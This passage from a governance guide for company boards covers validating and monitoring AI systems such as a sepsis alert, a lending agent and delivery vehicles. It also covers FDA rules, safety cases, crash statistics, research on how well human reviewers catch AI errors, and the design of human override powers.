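Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and saw no major differences beyond those expected from each group's sepsis rate. This is reassuring for the larger groups, but the evidence is weak for small ones. MetroHealth recorded only 30 Asian patients with sepsis among its 103,818 encounters, and with so few cases it would be hard to tell a sensitivity of 60% from one of 45%. A hospital with few patients in a group can extend its trial or pool results with similar hospitals.

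The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If staff tend to overlook sepsis in some group, the missed patients aren't counted, and the alert looks better for that group than it is. More data won't solve this problem. To find the missed patients, doctors would have to read the records of people who weren't treated for sepsis.

### Monitoring an alert that changes what staff do

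After launch, the hospital can track the number of alerts per day, the share of blood results that arrive on time, and the share of sepsis cases the alert catches. Suppose the alert normally catches 35 of 58 cases a month and this month catches 25. The standard deviation is √(58 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.7, so the drop is about 2.7 standard deviations and somebody should investigate. A laboratory may have renamed a test, so that the model no longer receives its results.

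Once clinicians see the alerts, the results become harder to interpret. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself makes a recorded case more likely. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk and checked that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the launch. Early treatment can also prevent organ damage, so that a correct alert is recorded as false. To avoid both problems, doctors can review a random sample of records each quarter, including those of patients without alerts, without knowing which ones the software flagged.

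Few hospitals have shown that they can monitor AI models over years. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that there is little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice. A board should therefore find out who monitors the models and whether they have time to do it.

### Which clinical software escapes FDA review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if the software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded programs for hospital administration and for storing patient records, among others. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains how it reads the four conditions that such software must meet:

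- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information about the patient or from the literature.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The guidance is nonbinding, but the conditions are in the statute. The sepsis alert doesn't meet them, and FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. A nurse who gets an alarm about a life-threatening condition probably won't have time to study how the software reached its conclusion. In another of the agency's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid review, but it is a device if it predicts an event in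 the next 24 hours.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed how it applies medical device rules to software that gives clinical advice. It does not intend to enforce those rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review notes that the agency had defended some of its stricter positions a year earlier. As a result of the change, more advice software will reach hospitals without FDA review, and the hospital's own validation may be the only independent validation those products receive.

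FDA review also establishes less than many directors assume. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This review assesses the product and doesn't determine what threshold a hospital should set. The hospital should still ask the supplier whether FDA has authorised its sepsis alert and, if not, on what grounds the supplier is selling it.

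The rules for generative AI are unsettled. The Congressional Research Service knew of no authorised generative device in June 2026. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices in August. The paper proposes sorting them by how independently they act and how serious a mistake would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the idea. A board that scores its systems on autonomy and consequence will already have most of the information needed to sort them this way. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, wants Congress to create a separate regime for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026).

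### Changes approved in advance

FDA regulates devices on the assumption that they stay much the same after authorisation, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. This is awkward for a supplier that wants to retrain its model every six months. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

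FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan for an AI device describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. A plan for the sepsis alert might allow the supplier to retrain it on recent patients, using the same inputs, and to release the new version only if it catches at least 60% of cases and at least 20% of its alerts are right. Extending the alert to children would fall outside such a plan. The guidance also covers labelling and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

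FDA authorises the supplier's tests, which may use other hospitals' patients. A retrained model could pass those tests and still need a new threshold at a hospital in Michigan. The hospital's contract should therefore guarantee notice of each update and enough time to run it silently before staff see its output. FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for fiscal 2027.

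### The safety case for a machine

A delivery company can run its driving software silently too, by letting a person drive while the software records what it would have done. But if the software would have turned left where the driver went straight, the recording can't show whether the vehicle would have hit anyone. Eventually the vehicle has to drive itself among people who never agreed to take part in a test, and before then the company needs a good reason to believe it is safe enough.

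A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe on the approved streets", and break it into narrower ones until each is small enough to test.

One of the narrower claims might be that the vehicle can stop for a cyclist who rides out from between parked cars 12 metres ahead. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds and slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 7.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h, so the claim holds. At 50 km/h it needs about 18 metres and would hit the cyclist at roughly 33 km/h. The claim depends on a speed limit, good brakes and sensors that detect the cyclist immediately, and each needs its own evidence. If the company later raises the speed limit, the safety case shows which tests are no longer valid.

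A safety case can also be a mere formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. The people who compiled it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and the independent adviser had not checked the work properly. A useful safety case lists the ways its claim could be false, and directors can ask the assessor which of those worried them most.

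### How independent the assessor should be

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software, defines three levels of independence for assessors. An independent person has had no part in the work being assessed and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation has its own management and resources. For most stages of a system's life, the 2010 edition sets the required level of independence according to the worst likely harm.

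| Worst harm | Assessor | If the design is new or complex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| Permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

A small delivery vehicle that could kill a cyclist would be in the second row, and machine learning makes its design new and complex, so the company should have at least a separate department review it. American bank supervisors now care more about how rigorous a review is than about who reports to whom. Machine safety engineers want rigour too, but when people could die, they don't let the company decide how independent its reviewers must be. Carmakers mostly work to ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles.

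Both standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a bug. A driverless vehicle can also crash when nothing is broken, for example if its software misclassifies a cyclist carrying a ladder. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products that work without a human supervisor. It calls for an independently assessed safety case and has long lists of things the company must consider, including machine learning, mapping, maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby. It sets no maximum crash rate, so a company could follow it closely and still choose too low a standard of safety. The board should therefore set that standard.

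### The rule of three

Test driving can provide some of the evidence, but much less than people expect. If the chance of a failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without any failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, since −ln 0.05 is 2.996. So after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

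Human drivers in the United States have had slightly more than one death per 100 million miles in recent years. To show a rate below one per 100 million, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each drive 100 miles a day would take 82 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles, even if the true rate were low.

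Software updates make the problem worse because the calculation assumes that every mile tests the same system. If the company releases a new version each month, the fleet drives only about 304,000 miles on each one, and a month without a death rules out only death rates above roughly one per 100,000 miles. The company can argue that most of the old miles still count because the update changed little. That argument may be reasonable, but it belongs in the safety case, where an assessor can challenge it.

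### What can supplement road miles

Engineers can stage dangerous situations on a test track instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. For example, they can send a dummy cyclist into the vehicle's path 300 times. If the vehicle stops every time, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 1%. But if a cyclist rides out like this once every 10,000 miles, a 1% failure rate would still mean a collision every million miles, so 300 runs aren't enough.

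Simulation can supply the rest. With 100,000 simulated runs and no collisions, the bound falls to 3 in 100,000, or one such collision in about 333 million miles. This bound is only as reliable as the simulator, so the engineers should repeat the 300 track tests in simulation and check that the vehicle brakes at the same points. They can also simulate only situations that someone has imagined or encountered, so they could miss one like the cyclist with the ladder.

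The company can also count injuries, airbag deployments and hard braking, which are more common than deaths and so provide usable numbers much sooner. A low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of fatal ones, because the causes may differ, but a high rate would be a good reason to stop.

### What Waymo's record shows

Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States and has the best public data. Waymo's own staff wrote the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

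The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has since published its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used crash reports that companies sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. This is the more persuasive of the two results because insurers have no obvious reason to favor Waymo, though the researchers had to judge which crashes people would have reported.

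Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied widely by city. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though over too few miles to be reliable. A company can't assume that its results in Phoenix will hold in San Francisco, just as a hospital can't assume that Emory's threshold will work for its own patients.

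The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's vehicles did not use freeways in the study period, and that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. Waymo's vehicles also often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are on board. An empty vehicle is no safer for pedestrians, so the separate pedestrian figures are more useful to a company whose vehicles carry only parcels.

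Waymo's newer figures run to March 2026 and cover more than 220 million miles. According to EVwire, the company reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 45. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 48. Because 3 is such a small count, the true reduction could be from about 82% to 99%, provided the human benchmark is right. The figures are strong evidence of a reduction in serious injuries. For deaths alone, 220 million miles is still fewer than the rule of three requires, even if no one had died.

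All of this evidence is about Waymo, so it shows that driverless vehicles can be safer than human drivers, but not whether the delivery company's own vehicles are. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. If the delivery company buys its driving software, the contract should require the supplier to report mileage and crashes by city and software version.

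## How well people catch and correct AI errors

Validation never removes every error, and companies usually expect their staff to catch the rest. A lender might ask loan officers to check its AI agent's refusals, and a hospital might rely on doctors to notice when a sepsis alert is wrong. In studies of this kind of work, bankers, doctors and judges catch some errors, miss many others and overrule a good deal of correct advice.

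### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews research on people before turning to AI software auditors, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes antibiotics because of a false sepsis alarm. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the system didn't flag, as when a nurse sees no alarm and overlooks a patient's worsening condition.

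The opposite tendency, rejecting correct advice, is called algorithm aversion. The same group of people can show both tendencies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public and found that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a way to measure automation bias in which people give their own answer before seeing the system's, and researchers count how often wrong advice makes them abandon a right answer. Counting all wrong final answers would exaggerate the bias, because some people would have been wrong without any advice.

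### When reviewers add more errors than they remove

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers check every decision. They fix 40% of the errors but wrongly reverse 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions.

| | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before review | 9,800 | 200 |
| Errors fixed | +80 | −80 |
| Correct decisions reversed | −98 | +98 |
| After review | 9,782 | 218 |

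The reviewers wrongly overturn only 1 in 100 correct decisions, but their review still increases the total number of errors. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Judged only by the number of errors, this review does not meet that standard.

Let p be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers fix, and f the share of correct decisions that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if dp > f(1 − p), or equivalently p > f/(d + f). If reviewers fix 40% of errors and reverse 1% of correct decisions, the break-even error rate is about 2.4%, and reviewing a system with a lower error rate adds more errors than it removes.

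At the board's limit of 0.5%, 20 of the lender's 4,000 daily refusals would be wrong. If these reviewers checked all 4,000, they would correct 8 of the 20 wrong refusals and approve about 40 applicants who should have been refused.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital might readily order 98 unnecessary blood tests to find 80 missed cases of sepsis. The lender has a harder choice, because some of the 40 people would take on debt they can't repay. Directors should therefore ask for both rates, d and f, since a report that reviewers "caught 80 errors" leaves out the 98 they made.

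Reviewers also tend to do worse as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for a target in simulated baggage images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find a target stop looking sooner. If an AI's loan decisions are wrong 2% of the time, a loan officer who approves them all without reading them is right 98% of the time, and may go months without learning about a mistake.

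### 1,411 bankers and recruiters

The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They each did as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also each received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to pay back.

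The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and hiring professionals in the two countries each compared 12 pairs of applicants. Bankers chose whom to lend to, and recruiters chose whom to hire to do the sums. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair AI and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants performed. It averaged €4.40 for bankers and €6.00 for recruiters.

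| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points repaid to bankers | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points if they had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums done for recruiters | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if they had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

With or without AI, participants did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

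Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, but German participants still favoured Germans, although that AI ignored nationality. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians.

The generic AI's effect on women is less clear. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that the bias in favour of women turned into discrimination against them. The main results in the longer publication describe only a smaller bias against men, though its summary also mentions a new bias against women. In both accounts, the professionals didn't filter out the AI's preference for men.

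Participants rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it than the other participants. So a company can't find out how its reviewers use a system by asking them.

The experiment has serious limits as a guide to real lending. Participants played an online game for a few euros and had no manager, customer or regulator to answer to. They chose between two applicants using six facts about each, whereas a loan officer reviewing a refusal can read a whole file. Some found the task unfamiliar, and results this close to chance suggest that many were guessing. The 55% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often loan officers would follow the lender's agent. The result on bias deserves more weight because these were professionals, and the researchers' warning made no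 measurable difference to how closely they followed the AI.

### Averages across hundreds of experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This second gap was clear in tasks where people choose from a fixed set of options, as loan officers do.

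The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
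| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Participants who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

The pattern has held for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, which the same researchers published in October 2026, used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, results varied widely between studies, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly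 good evidence for the pattern.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human reviewer to make a strong system safer, and more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews as AI improves. However, most of these experiments score decisions one at a time, so their averages don't include the later errors a reviewer can prevent by noticing a pattern. For example, a loan officer who notices that the agent misreads every weekly payslip can prevent thousands of errors.

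### Doctors who see wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

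In one trial, doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given flawed advice on three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the flawed advice affected scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

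Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

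In the two experiments, the advice was wrong in half the cases in Pakistan and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but each one might be harder to catch because doctors would have more reason to trust the system. The mammogram study began with ten correct suggestions to build this trust.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good AI advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

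Evidence from working clinics is more limited but less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but the comparison can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

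### Judges who depart from the algorithm

American bail judges provide some of the best field evidence. In many courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judge can overrule it. Researchers can observe misconduct only among defendants who were released, just as a lender can observe defaults only among borrowers it approved. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed methods to deal with this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

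*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the US economics research organisation NBER, reports that the judges studied overruled 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

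The better judges seem to have used different information. They were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult, according to the review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The study included only 62 judges, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

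Judges can be more accurate than the algorithms that advise them. In a randomised field trial of one such tool, covering 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges who never saw them. One analysis of the trial found that the tool was harsher than unaided judges and misclassified more people. Overruling a poor algorithm is often right, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are at fault.

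Recommendations can also influence people by shifting blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame when they follow a recommendation. A loan officer may likewise find it safer to agree with the agent, since they are unlikely to be blamed for a refusal it also recommended.

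There is less field evidence on loan officers. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, studied how front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work with automated credit models, and concluded that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The study was qualitative and didn't measure how often those judgements were right.

### Information, time and feedback

A reviewer is most likely to improve a decision when they know something the system doesn't. The loan officer could phone an employer to ask whether a payslip covers a week or a month. If the officer sees only the same inputs and score as the agent, their disagreement is more likely to be noise. Similarly, in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The link may not be causal, but it is a reason to give reviewers a separate task,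 such as resolving conflicting documents, rather than have them repeat the agent's.

Reviewers also need time, although *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree on how much time pressure worsens automation bias. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. People ran out of time, and many tried to check everything but found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

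Suppose the lender can pick out 1,000 doubtful decisions that contain 120 of the 200 errors. If the same reviewers checked only those, they would fix 48 errors and introduce about 9. Total errors would fall from 200 to 161, with a tenth of the work. The reviewers would probably do a little better in practice, because about one case in eight would contain an error, instead of one in fifty.

Feedback is the hardest condition to meet. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained in interviews that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Repayment records arrive too late to teach a loan officer much, but the officer can learn the next day whether an applicant's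 income figure was correct.

The people in these studies mostly judged one recommendation at a time. Someone reviewing the lender's agent would also have to notice errors in its intermediate steps, such as treating an empty credit file as a clean one, and there is little reason to expect that to be easier.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations have a mixed record. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check "Monthly income €1,400, from this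 payslip" if the payslip is on the screen, but can't easily check a list of the forty inputs that lowered a credit score.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a newer kind of explanation, a chart warning people how biased the AI might be against an ethnic group. They had 48 people without legal expertise decide on invented parole cases. With AI advice and the chart, participants' decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone, but only marginally less than with AI advice and no chart. The researchers had deliberately balanced the advice, so the result may not carry over to a biased system.

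Warnings attached to individual cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training were given six cases, three with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both signals together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes.

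A lender could flag uncertain predictions in a similar way, or hide them and let the loan officer decide unaided. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in *Unequal Uncertainty*, using consumer credit as an example. Groups with thinner credit histories tend to get more uncertain predictions, so either method could send more of their applications to slower and less consistent human review. Sargeant and colleagues consider flags safer under British discrimination law but are unsure whether they improve decisions.

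Making corrections easier should help people fix more AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Reviewers are therefore likely to leave more errors uncorrected if they can approve an AI's decision with one click but must fill in a form to reverse it.

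Public pressure doesn't seem to work as well. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. There is also some support for forced delay, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2021 alongside deciding first and showing advice only on request. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Deciding first is also slow, so the lender could use it for only a small share of its applications.

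## Building and documenting a human override

Reviewers miss many errors even when they try hard, so a company should work out in advance which errors a person could catch in time and what that person could then do. "Human override" can mean the power to reject an output before it takes effect, reverse a decision afterwards, limit what the system may do, or stop it altogether. A company can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a lender may be able to switch its agent off in seconds but not to hold back a single refusal letter.

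### What a person can do about each system

| | Lender's agent | Sepsis alert | Delivery vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject an output | Yes, if the software holds the letter | A false alarm, yes; a missed case gives nothing to reject | Only slow choices, such as a detour |
| Reverse it afterwards | A refusal, within days; a paid-out loan, hardly | Unneeded antibiotics, yes; lost hours, no | Not a collision |
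| Limit the system | Lower the loan cap, or send some applicants to staff | Change the threshold, or switch it off on one ward | Fewer streets, lower speeds, no rain |
| Stop it | Yes | Yes, if the wards know | Yes, but too late for most collisions |
| Safe fallback | Manual underwriting | Ordinary clinical monitoring | A controlled stop |

The lender has the most time for human review, because an applicant who waits an extra hour for a letter loses little. A wrongful refusal can be reversed if someone notices soon enough, but a wrongful approval is harder to reverse because the borrower may already have spent the money. Someone therefore needs to review doubtful approvals before the lender pays out the loan.

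If the lender stops the agent, loan officers go back to manual underwriting, deciding from the documents and the written lending rules. At 12 minutes each, 10,000 applications a day would take 2,000 hours of work and require more than 330 people. A team of 17 could decide about 510 a day. The lender should therefore settle in advance which applicants go first and what to tell the rest. Waiting applications must stay undecided, because if the software automatically refuses any that time out, stopping the agent would cause thousands of wrongful refusals.

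When the sepsis alert misses a case, the only override is for a nurse to act without it, so the hospital should tell staff plainly that they don't need an alert to call a doctor. The fallback is ordinary monitoring, in which nurses measure vital signs on a schedule and score them on a chart. If the hospital switches the alert off, it has to tell the wards, because the screen shows no warnings both when the software has found nothing and when it isn't running.

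At 30 km/h, a delivery vehicle covers 8.3 metres a second. If the operator takes five seconds to notice a problem and press the button, the vehicle travels about 42 metres before it starts to brake. Limits set beforehand therefore protect people better than the button does. The stop itself also has to be designed, because a vehicle that simply cuts its power may come to rest on a level crossing. In a controlled stop, the vehicle slows down, pulls over where it safely can and turns on its hazard lights. It should do the same on its own if it loses contact with the control room.

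### Twelve assumptions about the person in charge

A documented override can still fail in practice. The *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in September 2025, discusses twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide, know what to do, and can intervene through their screens. The paper offers no legal interpretation, and its cases are illustrative, so they don't show how common each failure is.

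Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had too many cases, little training and no clear rules on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices before the government sent them to welfare recipients. Many let the notices through without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

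The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means to intervene, the information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", which roughly means trying to prevent harm. The Polish advisers lacked the freedom to overrule the output. The Australian staff had the power to object, but management had given them a reason not to use it.

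Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were acting on its own. If loan officers approve nearly everything the agent proposes and nobody has checked whether they are right to, the board should keep the agent's risk score at the level of an unsupervised system. The paper also warns against using oversight to excuse a weak system, since a company that expects its staff to catch errors may test less carefully.

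### From the trigger to the written reason

The lender can't review every decision, so it needs rules for which ones to hold. Suppose it sends 5% of applications, or 500 a day, to loan officers. About 400 could be cases with a warning sign, such as documents that disagree, an empty credit file, or an income far below normal for the applicant's job. The other 100 should be a random sample, because the warning signs cover only the faults someone has thought of. The lender also needs separate triggers for limiting or stopping the whole agent, which the board will have agreed on before launch.

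Each override power needs a named holder and a deputy. Any loan officer might reject or reverse a decision, a team leader might send a whole group of applicants to manual review, and a duty manager might stop the agent. The agent should run only when someone on duty can stop it, including overnight. Fairly junior staff should be able to stop it, but restarting it should require a senior manager and a validator. If the agent works around the clock, stopping it needlessly for an hour delays about 420 applications, while leaving it running for an hour with a real fault could send out about 170 unreliable refusals.

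The lender might allow one working day to review a held decision. If nobody has reviewed it by then, the software should pass the case to the team leader rather than send out the agent's decision automatically. Otherwise, a long queue could cause decisions to go out unreviewed without anyone having chosen to skip the review.

The reviewer needs the original documents, the steps the agent took, and ideally something the agent didn't have, such as the employer's phone number. Training should include real cases in which the system was wrong. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen failures during training showed less automation bias. Reviewers should also know which kind of mistake is worse in their job. If a hospital wants nurses to worry more about missed cases than about false alarms, it should tell them so.

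Loan officers may feel safer agreeing with the agent, so the lender should state in writing that a reasonable override is good work even if the agent turns out to have been right. The lender shouldn't grade officers on how often they agree with it, but managers can still check whether an officer's reasons make sense.

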